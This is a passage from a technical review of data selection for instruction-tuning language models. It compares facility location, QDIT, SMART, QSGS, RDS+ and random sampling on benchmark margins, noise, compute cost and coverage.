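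They tested the trained models in three ways. Claude 2 compared their answers with those of a model trained on all 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, where a score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses. A reward model scored the answers, and six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and reading. The "worst 10%" rows cover the prompts on which each model received its lowest rewards. These are the averages over the five pools:

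| Measure | Random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, all prompts | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Claude 2, worst 10% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Reward, worst 10% | 2.21 | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| Six benchmarks | 50.11 | 50.48 | 51.47 |

Quality selection accounts for about 60% of QDIT's gain over random selection in the Claude 2 comparison on all prompts. More than half of the rest comes from the Alpaca pool. Quality selection also accounts for over four fifths of the gain in the lowest rewards, but this result is partly circular because the reward model used in the test appears to be the same one used to select the data for four of the pools.

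Facility location contributed more to the other two measures, accounting for about two thirds of the gain in Claude 2's judgements of the worst 10% and nearly three quarters of the gain on the benchmarks. However, the worst prompts can differ between models, so the worst-10% result is not a comparison on a fixed set of hard prompts.

Much of QDIT's benchmark gain over quality selection came from recovering performance that quality selection had lost relative to random selection. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, random selection from the UltraChat pool scored 26.2, quality selection 17.0 and QDIT 26.7. In the Alpaca pool, QDIT also improved on quality selection, but its benchmark average was 0.7 points below random selection.

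The main comparison in Bukharin and colleagues' QDIT paper doesn't include facility location alone. When they reduced α to 0.1, which gives most of the weight to facility location, performance dropped substantially. Their tables give no standard errors, so the small differences between quality selection and QDIT may be noise.

Chen and colleagues later tested QDIT on newer models while evaluating MIG, their own label-based method. They used a different quality score, taken from DEITA, a method that favours high-scoring examples and skips any that are too similar to one already chosen. Comparing QDIT with DEITA gives a rough idea of what facility location adds beyond quality scores and the removal of near-copies. The table shows the average over knowledge tests and judged conversations, with a budget of 6,000 examples for X_sota and 50,000 for the other pools.

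| Pool | Model | Random | DEITA | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.81 | 52.83 | 53.12 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 48.51 | 47.69 | 48.84 |
| Tulu 3 | Qwen2.5 7B | 57.32 | 58.11 | 58.50 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.34 | 47.08 | 47.80 |
| X_sota | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.81 | 40.15 | 40.81 |

QDIT beat random selection by 0.3 to 3.5 points and DEITA by 0.3 to 1.2. Each random score comes from a single draw. The largest gain, on OpenHermes, is partly due to the random subset's unusually low MMLU score of 51.2, compared with 63.6 for QDIT.

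IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. QDIT scored below random selection on it in all five settings, by 0.9 to 7.2 points, a weakness that the averages don't show. DEITA beat random selection in three of the five settings and scored 0.9 and 3.7 points below it in the other two, so the quality scores probably explain only part of QDIT's weakness. The instruction embeddings may explain more of it, because a sentence-embedding model could place two essay requests close together even if only one has a strict word limit. Choosing both would then add little to the facility-location objective.

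### Dividing a budget among tasks

In *SMART*, Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan (2024) used submodular functions to decide how many examples to take from each task and which ones. Their pool, FLAN 2022, has 17.6 million examples across 1,840 labelled tasks, many of them similar. They embedded the prompts with GTE-large, a sentence-embedding model, and represented each task by the average of its prompt embeddings.

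The first stage ranks the tasks greedily with a function called graph cut:

f(S) = sum over i in V, j in S of w(i, j) − λ × sum over i, j in S of w(i, j)

Here V is the set of all tasks. The first sum rewards tasks that resemble many others, and the second penalises similarity among the chosen tasks. Each task's share of the budget is proportional to 1 + g + g²/2, the formula from *INGENIOUS*, where g is now the task's gain. If three tasks had gains of 2, 1 and 0, they would get 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples from a budget of 8,500. The second stage uses facility location to choose the examples within each task.

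Graph cut worked better than facility location in the first stage. With facility location, a few central tasks had very high gains and the rest had almost none, because one task is enough to represent a whole cluster. In the second stage, facility location was best when the budget covered all 1,840 tasks. When the budget covered only a few tasks, and each could supply many examples, functions that emphasized diversity more did better.

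The table gives the combined MMLU and BBH score for Llama 2 7B. The random scores average three subsets.

| Budget | Random | Equal number per task | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 38.05 | 36.27 | 39.80 |
| 50,000 | 39.14 | 41.04 | 43.03 |
| 100,000 | 41.16 | 42.11 | 44.96 |
| 200,000 | 43.79 | 43.96 | 46.70 |
| 400,000 | 46.01 | 46.29 | 47.65 |

SMART gained 1.6 to 3.9 points over random selection, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from facility location. Measuring that would require keeping SMART's task budgets and drawing the examples within each task at random. At 50,000 examples, giving every task the same budget gained 1.9 points, so task proportions matter.

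Renduchintala and colleagues also chose the two functions using Llama 2's scores on the same benchmarks. Mistral 7B is a fairer test because they didn't use it for that choice. On Mistral, SMART's margins over random selection were 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2 points for budgets from 25,000 to 200,000. On a third model, Falcon 7B, SMART beat random selection by more than six points on MMLU at three of four budgets. However, Falcon scored only 20% to 25% when trained on the random subsets, no better than guessing among four options, so the gain may only mean that SMART's subsets taught it to answer in the expected format.

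### Query-based selection

Graph cut can also select examples for a particular task. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, replace the first sum with an estimate of how much each example would help on a small set of target examples:

f(S) = sum over x in S of relevance(x) − λ × sum over pairs in S of w(x, x′)

Suppose QSGS, the method of Zhao and colleagues, has already chosen the most relevant example. A near-copy with relevance 9 and a similarity penalty of 4 would add 5, so QSGS would choose an unrelated example with relevance 7 first. It calculates both relevance and similarity from compressed gradients, which are computed after training the model on a random 5% of the pool. QSGS also adds as many as ten synthetic examples for parts of the target task that the chosen subset doesn't cover.

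They selected 0.5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, or about 1,350, and averaged the results over three seeds. They used a larger pool for Llama 3. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Model | MMLU, random | MMLU, QSGS | TydiQA, random | TydiQA, QSGS | BBH, random | BBH, QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.0 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 60.4 | 53.9 | 57.5 | 51.5 | 53.2 |
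| Llama 3 8B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 |

QSGS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. The margins were smallest with Llama 3 (2024), the newest of the three models. BM25, a much simpler method that matches examples to the target by the words they share, scored 39.8 on BBH with Llama 2, only 0.3 points below QSGS.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that QSGS's lead over a method that ranks examples by relevance alone grows as the budget shrinks. Its lead over random selection doesn't follow this pattern. On MMLU with Llama 2, QSGS beat random selection by 4.6 points with 5% of the pool, 2.6 with 1% and 2.9 with 0.5%.

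They also tried other objectives with the same gradients. On MMLU, k-centre scored 1.6 points lower than graph cut. Facility location scored lower than ranking by relevance alone, which reached 45.9, so facility location was at most 0.9 points above the random average of 45.0 (standard deviation 1.3).

Facility location did poorly here because it had to represent the target examples instead of the pool. Zhao and colleagues found that it saturated after about ten choices, which made the rest of the selection effectively random. Some saturation is unavoidable with few targets, because the score reaches its maximum once the pool example closest to each target has been chosen. With m targets, that takes at most m choices. MMLU's usual five examples for each of 57 subjects would give 285 targets, far fewer than the 1,350 examples to be chosen. This limit doesn't apply in a test like Bhatt and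 colleagues', where the score sums over 99,000 prompts.

### A test in reinforcement learning

*DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) tested facility location in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several attempts and learns from their rewards, rather than in instruction tuning. It trained Qwen2.5 7B to check claims against documents by asking and answering smaller questions. Each run took days, so a small training set was especially useful.

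One run used facility location on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to choose about 5,000 of 17,328 claims. A second run used a uniform random subset of the same final size, 5,464 claims.

| Test | Random | Facility location |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks related to the training data | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| CoverBench | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 77.4 | 77.0 |

The two training sets differed in other ways. The facility-location set had equal numbers of true and false claims, and the number of claims allotted to each source was proportional to the square root of the source's size. A source with 900 claims would therefore be allotted three times as many as a source with 100, instead of nine times as many. Roy Dipta and colleagues then added 464 claims with long documents. CoverBench contains many long documents, so these additions may explain some of the 4.3-point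 gain.

The experiment had only one run for each selection method, and CoverBench scores seem to vary a lot. In another experiment, Roy Dipta and colleagues kept the same selected claims and changed how many of them had correct labels. The CoverBench score was 60.6 with 10% of the labels, 54.3 with half and 62.5 with all of them. They suggest a reason for the dip, but noise could also explain it.

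Before training, Roy Dipta and colleagues also compared the claims each objective selected. Farthest-first, the usual algorithm for k-centre, took 12.5% of its subset from the most isolated claims, compared with 7.6% for facility location and about 5% expected from a random draw. This supports the explanation that outliers lowered k-centre's scores in the FLAN V2 experiment, although they didn't train a model on the farthest-first subset.

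### Margins and other differences

Without quality scores, task labels, target examples or rebalancing, facility location never beat random selection by more than about 2.2 points. All the larger margins came from methods that used at least one of these (see the last column of the table).

| Study | Objective | Embedding | Pool | Budget | Margin over random, in points | Other differences from random |
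|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Facility location, RBF kernel | Last hidden state of the prompt | 99,000 | 20,000 to 45,000 | −0.6 to 2.2 | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Facility location | Average of last-layer hidden states | 262,000 | 10% of training steps | 0.1 to 2.2 | New subsets during training |
| Shen and colleagues | Facility location (CRAIG) | Gradients | About 900,000 | 5% | 0.5 to 0.6 | Weighted examples, in CRAIG's usual form |
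| Bukharin and colleagues | Facility location plus quality | Sentence embedding of the instruction | 15,000 to 1.3 million | 1,000 to 10,000 | −0.7 to 2.8 on benchmarks | Quality scores |
| Chen and colleagues, testing QDIT | Facility location plus quality | Sentence embedding of the instruction | 306,000 to 1 million | 6,000 or 50,000 | 0.3 to 3.5 | Quality scores |
| Renduchintala and colleagues | Graph cut across tasks, facility location within them | Sentence embedding of the prompt | 17.6 million | 25,000 to 400,000 | 1.6 to 3.9 with Llama 2; −0.5 to 0.6 with Mistral | Task labels and proportions |
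| Zhao and colleagues | Targeted graph cut | Gradients | About 270,000 | 0.5% | 1.3 to 4.4 | Target examples, synthetic data |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues | Facility location within groups | Sentence embedding of the claim | 17,328 | 5,464 | −0.4 to 4.3 | Balanced labels and sources, added long documents |

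## Large tests against random sampling, and the cost of selection

Facility location's gain of at most about two points is worthwhile only if it persists in larger pools and requires less compute than alternatives such as training on more randomly sampled data.

### Six methods against five random draws

In 2024, the evidence from large pools favoured random sampling. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has just over a million, and from the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on each subset and on five random subsets of the same size.

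Four of the six methods score examples one at a time. LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a target set, and IFD selects examples whose instructions do little to help predict the responses. SelectIT uses the model's own ratings, and the fourth method selects the examples with the highest loss.

The other two methods select for diversity. ZIP selects texts that compress poorly together, which means they repeat little. DiverseEvol uses k-centre, with embeddings from a model that it retrains as the subset grows. Facility location wasn't among the six. Xia and colleagues considered one submodular method, DQ, but dropped it because it needed more than a terabyte of memory. Sparse tables or partitioning can avoid this problem.

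They also changed DiverseEvol to save memory, choosing all of a round's examples at once instead of one at a time. The changed version didn't update distances after each choice, so it could choose many similar outliers in one round. Farthest-first selection doesn't need a full distance table, so the memory limit came from the implementation.

The table gives average scores for 10,000 examples. The average covers five benchmarks but counts IFEval twice, under a strict and a loose scoring rule.

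| Pool and model | Random, average (range) | LESS | IFD | SelectIT | Highest loss | DiverseEvol | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 58.1 (57.0 to 59.3) | 55.5 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 53.0 (51.6 to 54.0) | 50.8 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 59.2 (58.5 to 59.6) | 53.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 53.4 (52.8 to 54.4) | 53.5 | 53.1 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 54.6 |

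Only four of the 24 results are more than a point above the random average, and no method beat that average by that much in more than two settings. Xia and colleagues ran a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The lowest of the 24 p-values was 0.30, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

That test had almost no chance of finding a difference, because it pooled scores from different benchmarks. For Qwen2 on OpenHermes, the published p-values for DiverseEvol and ZIP match those from comparing each method's six scores and their average with the 35 corresponding numbers for the random subsets. An IFEval score of 41 then ranks below every GSM8K score from the random subsets, however good it is for IFEval. A method that gained five points on every benchmark would still get a p-value of 0.11, and it would need to gain about ten points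 on each to reach 0.05.

Comparing only the averages is more sensitive, but five random draws are still few. If a method were no different from random sampling, it would beat all five draws one time in six, so a test based on ranks could never give a p-value below 0.17. A test that assumes normally distributed scores can give a lower p-value, but to pass it, a single run would have to beat the random average by 1.1 to 2.2 points, depending on the setting. Two of the 24 results pass (ZIP and highest loss for Qwen2 on WildChat), and about one would pass by chance alone.

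A method whose true gain equals the required margin would pass only about half the time. The facility-location gains of 1.6 and 1.9 points that Bhatt and colleagues reported with 45,000 prompts fall within that range of margins. The experiment is therefore evidence against large gains, but it can't rule out gains as small as theirs.

DiverseEvol may have a real advantage over random sampling. With Qwen2, it beat all five random draws in both pools at both budgets, and its lead over the random average reached 2.5 points on OpenHermes with 50,000 examples. But with Llama 3 on WildChat, it scored more than a point below the random average at both budgets, mainly because of poor programming scores.

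Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. As evidence, they clustered OpenHermes and applied each of the four scoring methods within the clusters, which raised six of the eight averages. But all eight stayed below the average for random sampling, so clustering recovered only some of the performance lost through scoring.

Choosing long examples within clusters worked better. With Llama 3, it beat the random average by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, but with Qwen2 the differences were 0.1 and −0.6. Long examples take more compute to train on, so two subsets of 10,000 examples can require considerably different amounts.

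### Rankings that changed with the test

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, asked whether a selection method that wins in one experiment also wins in similar ones. They trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools that each held 15,000 to 196,000 examples. They compared four selection methods against three random draws on four sets of benchmarks.

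None of the methods used facility location. Alpagasus selects the examples that GPT-3.5 rates highest, and another method selects those with the longest responses. Cherry ranks examples by IFD and uses clusters only to choose data for an initial round of training. Only DEITA, which skips near-copies, had a diversity rule in the final selection. It was also the only method that consistently beat random sampling on AlpacaEval, although its lead shrank between 5,000 and 10,000 examples.

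The rankings of the other methods depended on the budget and the benchmark. On Dolly, the smallest pool, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Random sampling came last on MMLU but was competitive on a broader average that included MMLU. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval, both meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, had little or no correlation.

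Noise could explain much of the change in rankings between tests. Diddee and Ippolito used 300 AlpacaEval prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about three points. Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least half their examples. If the true differences between methods are small, rankings will change from test to test even when no method's advantage depends on the pool or the budget. Whether the changes come from noise or from the pool and budget, a developer can't rely on one published ranking.

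Diddee and Ippolito also repeated their experiments with LoRA and found no visible correlation between its IFEval scores and those from full tuning. This raises the question of whether the facility-location results of Bhatt and colleagues, who used LoRA, would hold under full tuning. However, Diddee and Ippolito used the same learning rate for both methods, which is low for LoRA, so the mismatch may be due more to the settings than to LoRA itself.

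### Targeted selection from millions of examples

In 2025, Ivison and colleagues responded to this kind of pessimism by testing nine approaches, including two forms of random sampling, on larger pools. RDS+ did best; it compares the last-layer hidden states of pool examples with those of a few queries from each target task.

"Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning" first chose a separate subset of 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained Llama 2 7B on each subset. When the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples, the average score across the tasks rose from 46.4 to 50.5 for RDS+, while most other methods got worse. Balanced random sampling, which draws equally from each source where possible, fell from 42.2 to 41.1.

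They then chose a single subset of 326,000 for all seven tasks:

| Selection | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 44.5 | 18.0 | 48.9 |
| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 21.8 | 51.8 |
| Mixture chosen by people (Tulu 2) | 49.5 | 22.7 | 53.9 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 35.2 | 53.5 |

GSM8K accounts for more than half of RDS+'s 3.4-point lead over balanced random sampling. On the other six tasks the lead is 1.7 points, and the human mixture does slightly better than RDS+.

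Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from a second pool of 4.8 million to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model averaged 76.1 with data chosen by RDS+ and 74.7 with balanced random sampling. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, and the RDS+ model scored lower on BBH and programming.

RDS+ selects examples that resemble its queries, not examples that represent the pool, so these gains don't show that representative subsets beat random ones. About 70% of the 5.8 million examples come from Open Orca, and a uniform random subset keeps that proportion. RDS+ can leave out most of Open Orca if the queries resemble other data. Uniform sampling, which matches the pool most closely, scored the lowest of the four selections in the table. Facility location needn't copy the pool's proportions either, but it doesn't use any information about the test tasks, such as GSM8K.

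Ivison and colleagues also tried queries from outside the tests. With prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, RDS+ averaged 50.4 on the first pool, nearly as high as with queries from the test tasks. On the second pool, RDS+ with the same prompts averaged 67.3, more than seven points below random sampling. With WildChat queries, RDS+ beat balanced random sampling by only 0.3 points on the first pool. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of queries, even when the queries are meant to be general.

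### Later tests

Nayak and colleagues retested RDS+ in 2026 with budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples and three runs per method. With Llama 2 7B, RDS+ beat random sampling on GSM8K at every budget. On programming, random sampling was competitive at the larger budgets, and on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro it matched or beat many of the targeted methods.

They also tested the assumption behind RDS+, that examples whose hidden states are more similar to those of the queries are more useful for training. They sorted the pool into ten groups by similarity, trained on 500 examples from each, and measured the loss on the queries. Similarity correlated only weakly with lower loss, and on BBH the farthest group sometimes gave the lowest loss. The correlation was strong for LESS, which uses gradients. With a different pool, though, RDS+ matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks themselves.

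Nayak and colleagues found that targeting helps less as the budget grows, while Ivison and colleagues found that it is worth the compute only at large budgets. Both can be true, because the gain in points may shrink while the compute needed to embed the pool, which doesn't depend on the budget, becomes a smaller part of the total.

Other results are mixed. In the 2026 experiments by Shu and colleagues, RDS+ scored lower than both training on the full pool and their own method. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that its targeted method reduced test loss compared with random sampling, but only slightly when the pool and the target came from the same source, since targeting then has less to correct. Pandia and colleagues found that random sampling was often better than choosing by difficulty, which they attribute to coverage.

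In the most recent test that includes facility location, from November 2026, Cui, Cui and colleagues (*H-MSAE*, 2026) compared their own method with several others, including QDIT. Each method chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3. The table shows QDIT's lead, in points, over one uniform random subset. The overall lead is the average of the other two columns.

| Model | Six objective benchmarks | Three judged by a model | Overall |
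|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, already instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

QDIT beat random sampling overall on all six models. Its largest lead probably reflects a bad run of the random baseline, because Qwen3 8B scored 70 on GSM8K after training on random data, while the smaller 4B model scored 83. On the other five models, QDIT's average lead on objective benchmarks was less than 0.1 points, and nearly all the gain came from conversations that another model judged. QDIT scored below random sampling on IFEval with every model, as it did in the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues.

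Part of the remaining gain may come from conversation length. Cui and colleagues ran a separate test on Qwen3 4B with random subsets that favoured long conversations. These averaged 56.6 over three training runs, compared with 55.5 for the uniform random subset and 56.8 for QDIT. QDIT's choices don't depend on the model being trained, so all six comparisons may use the same subset. That would make them weaker evidence than six independent wins.

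H-MSAE gives some evidence for coverage. It converts each embedding into a small number of active features and rewards subsets that cover many features, with diminishing returns for each one. On Qwen3 4B, it beat random subsets with the same mix of lengths by 2.2 points, averaged over three training runs. Choosing by quality alone, again with the same mix of lengths, gained 1.5 points. Coverage therefore seems to add about 0.7 points to quality scoring, although H-MSAE's objective differs from facility location.

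### What each step costs

These comparisons give every method the same number of examples, but random sampling leaves more compute for training. A developer, for example, might use facility location to choose 50,000 examples from a million, then tune a model of about 8 billion parameters on them for two epochs.

Ivison and colleagues needed 87 H100 GPU-hours to embed 4.8 million examples, or about 18 GPU-hours per million. They report that tuning took half an hour on one GPU for 10,000 examples and 62 hours on eight GPUs for 2.5 million. The larger run used about two GPU-hours per 10,000 examples, roughly four times the rate of the smaller one.

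| Step | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Embed 1 million examples | 18 |
| Compare all pairs and keep 100 neighbours for each example | under 0.1 |
| Choose 50,000 with stochastic greedy | under 0.1 |
| Tune on 50,000 examples | 2.5 to 10 |

The second and third rows are estimates. Comparing a trillion pairs of 4,096-number embeddings takes about 8 × 10^15 operations, which an H100 running at a fifth of its top speed would finish in less than a minute. With ε = 0.01, stochastic greedy computes 4.6 million gains, each over about 100 neighbours. Plain greedy selection on the full table of pairwise similarities would require 5 × 10^16 comparisons, which would take 14 hours at a trillion per second, even if the table fitted in memory.

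Cui and colleagues measured a similar pattern. On one B200 GPU, embedding 939,000 examples took 3 hours and 13 minutes, quality scoring took 4 hours and 2 minutes, and selection took 29 seconds.

In the example, selection takes roughly two to seven times as much compute as tuning. A developer who skipped selection could use those 18 hours to tune on another 92,000 to 364,000 random examples. A fair comparison at equal compute would therefore match 50,000 selected examples against about 140,000 to 410,000 random ones. For 500,000 selected examples, tuning would take 25 to 99 GPU-hours, and selection would add 18% to 73% to that time.

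A general rule follows from the earlier estimate that embedding a text takes about a third as much computing as one training pass over it. Embedding n examples therefore costs as much as training on

n / (3E)

examples for E epochs, if the same model does both. For a million examples and two epochs, that is 167,000, which is inside the range above.

The sentence model in QDIT is smaller, with about 110 million parameters, so embedding the pool with it would take about 0.25 GPU-hours instead of 18. Quality scoring would then use the most compute.

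Some methods cost more than training on the whole pool. Diddee and Ippolito calculated the price of renting eight GPUs for each step:

| Pool | DEITA selection | Cherry selection | Tuning on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,000 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN, 88,000 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
| Evol, 196,000 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

Only DEITA on the largest pool took less compute than tuning on all the data. In the other cases, selection makes sense only if the subset produces a better model or the developer will use the subset many times.

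### Results at equal compute

When scores have nearly stopped rising, extra random data adds little, so a selection method can outperform random sampling at equal total compute even if selection takes several times as much compute as tuning.

Ivison and colleagues counted the compute RDS+ uses to process the pool and found that it overtook balanced random sampling once it selected about 326,000 examples or more. By their formula, selecting and training on that many examples takes as much compute as training on a random subset of about 2.3 million. The formula counts two passes over the pool, but computing the embeddings takes only one, so RDS+ may overtake random sampling at a smaller selection size. Even with a single pass, selecting 10,000 examples would take about 100 times as much compute as tuning on them.

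QDIT's advantage looks less secure. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 53.1 with 50,000 of the Tulu 3 examples, compared with 51.8 for 50,000 random examples and 53.6 for all 939,000. QDIT used the DEITA scores, and the timings in *H-MSAE* suggest that computing both scores for this pool takes 2.4 times as long as embedding it with an 8-billion-parameter model. By the rule above, that time would be enough to train for three epochs on about 250,000 more random examples. If the average rises linearly with the logarithm of the subset's size, 300,000 random examples would average about 52.9, and QDIT's lead would fall from 1.3 points to 0.2.

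Facility location alone may keep more of its lead over random sampling in the experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, because their budget of 45,000 prompts was almost half of the pool. LoRA training takes about two thirds as much computing as full tuning, so embedding all 99,000 prompts took at most as much computing as training for two epochs on 25,000 more examples. Random sampling could therefore use up to 70,000 prompts with the same computing. Interpolating between the scores for 45,000 and 90,000 random prompts gives about 47.1 on MMLU and 40.1 on BBH for 70,000, compared with 47.6 and 41.3 for facility location. Its lead falls from 1.6 to 0.5 points on MMLU, which is within the noise, and from 1.9 to 1.2 on BBH.

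### When people write the responses

The computing cost of selection hardly matters if a developer still has to pay people for the responses. At $2 per GPU-hour, embedding a million prompts costs at most $36, less than a single expert answer at $100. Skipping selection would save too little to buy another answer, so a fair comparison uses subsets with the same number of responses.

Saving 5% of 50,000 answers would be worth $250,000, so even a small gain could justify selection. However, if the selection is made before the answers are written, the embedding can use only the prompt. In the 200,000-example test by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+ beat balanced random sampling by 4.2 points when it embedded whole examples, but by only 1.0 when it embedded prompts alone. Bhatt and colleagues also embedded only prompts, and facility location beat random sampling at their two larger budgets.

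### Reusing one subset

A developer who trains many models on one subset only has to select it once. Over ten training runs, the 18 GPU-hours of selection in the example average 1.8 per run, enough to train on 9,000 to 36,000 extra random examples each time. The developer can also reuse the stored embeddings to select subsets of other sizes or, with a targeted method, to select data for a new task after embedding a few queries.

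Reusing a selected subset works best when the selection doesn't depend on the model being trained. Facility location on embeddings from a fixed model gives a single subset that can be used for every later model. LESS computes gradients at three checkpoints of a particular model, so a new model may require new gradients. Computing the gradients at all three checkpoints takes about nine times as many operations as embedding the pool once. Ivison and colleagues didn't run LESS on their 5.8 million examples because it would have required too much compute.

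Trying several selection methods can cost more than tuning on all the data. By Diddee and Ippolito's figures, a developer who tried Alpagasus, Cherry and DEITA on the Evol pool would spend about $607 on selection, compared with $216 for tuning on the whole pool. The developer would then have to train and test a model on each subset, preferably several times, to compare them.

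## Why random subsets already cover much of the pool

Random sampling is hard to beat partly because a few thousand random examples already include nearly every common kind of example in a pool. Suppose a group of similar examples makes up a share p of the pool. The probability that a random draw of k examples misses the whole group is about

(1 − p)^k

| Share of the pool | Examples in a pool of 1 million | Missed at k = 1,000 | Missed at k = 10,000 | Missed at k = 50,000 |
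|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.004% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A budget of 3/p lowers the chance of missing a group to about 5%.

The groups that a random sample misses contain little of the pool. If a group makes up a fraction p of the pool, k random draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so it adds p(1 − p)^k to the missed share on average. This is never more than 1/(ek), where e is about 2.72, because large groups are rarely missed and small ones hold few examples. With G groups, the missed share therefore averages at most G/(ek), which is 3.7% for 1,000 groups and a budget of 10,000 examples. Suppose the test questions have the same mix of groups as the pool, and seeing examples from a group raises accuracy on its questions by ten points. A method that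 missed no group would then gain at most 0.37 points over random sampling on average.

A smaller budget leaves more room for improvement. With 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, the limit rises to 3.7 points. Pools with many small groups also leave more room. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues, 2025) used 90,000 examples from FLAN V2 that cover 1,691 tasks. If the tasks were equally large, a random draw of 1,000 examples would miss any given task 55% of the time, and a draw of 10,000 would miss it 0.3%.

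A rare skill can also count for more in the test than in the pool. If one of six benchmarks tests a skill found in only 0.01% of the pool, that skill determines a sixth of the average score, yet 37% of random subsets of 10,000 examples don't include it.

Finally, random sampling wastes part of the subset when the pool is full of near-copies. If near-copies of a few examples make up 70% of the pool, they also make up about 70% of a random subset. Leaving them out would make room for more than three times as many other examples. However, a developer could also remove the near-copies first and then sample at random.

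### Difficulty and coverage

Pandia and colleagues tested whether coverage explains why random sampling often beats choosing difficult examples. They compared random sampling with five difficulty scores:

- **Perplexity** is high when the model gives the correct response a low probability.
- **Confidence** is the probability of the correct response, adjusted for its length and averaged over training epochs. Low confidence counts as difficult.
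- **Variability** measures how much that probability changes between epochs.
- **Variance of gradients** measures how much the effect of the input words on the model's output changes during training.
- **Pointwise V-usable information** measures how much the question helps a model predict the response. Computing it requires training one model with the questions and another without them.

They trained the same two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on the most difficult 1% to 75% of the three multiple-choice datasets from their layer comparison (Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA). Among the difficulty scores, variability did best on Social IQa and variance of gradients did best on the other two. Random sampling was competitive throughout and often the best method. Every score except perplexity requires training on the full dataset first, which defeats much of the purpose of selection.

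In their measure of coverage, P(j) is the share of the pool in cluster j, Q(j) is the share of the subset, and M(j) is the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P(j) log[P(j)/M(j)] + ½ Σ Q(j) log[Q(j)/M(j)]

The divergence is 0 when the subset has the same cluster proportions as the pool and 0.69 when they share no clusters. A low divergence means high coverage in this sense.

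This divergence is low when a subset's proportions are close to the pool's, even if the subset misses a rare kind of example. For the earlier pool of 900 arithmetic problems, 90 programming tasks and 10 poem requests, a subset with nine arithmetic problems, one programming task and no poem requests has a divergence of 0.004. A subset with four arithmetic problems, three programming tasks and three poem requests contains every kind of example, but its divergence is 0.16.

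Random subsets had the lowest average divergence on all three datasets, with both models and at every budget. Pandia and colleagues found rank correlations between a subset's divergence and the trained model's accuracy ranging from −0.71, for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA, to −0.90, for OLMo 2 on Social IQa. Subsets closer to the pool's proportions therefore tended to produce more accurate models.

### Does better coverage cause higher accuracy?

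These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each combines subsets of different sizes. A subset with 1% of the pool could come entirely from one cluster, but one with 75% can't differ much from the pool, whichever method chose it, since no cluster's share can grow by more than a third. Divergence therefore tends to fall as the budget grows, while accuracy tends to rise because the model trains on more examples, so the two could be strongly correlated even if coverage had no effect. Calculating the correlations separately at each budget would remove this problem.

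Random sampling's first place on coverage also follows almost by definition. A subset scores higher the more closely it matches the pool's proportions, and a random subset matches them on average.

Changing coverage directly is a better test. Pandia and colleagues did this with their clustering method, which draws one example at random from each cluster. It roughly tied with random sampling on the three question-answering datasets. They argue that we should expect a tie if random subsets already cover these datasets well. That is plausible, but a tie would also occur if coverage didn't matter.

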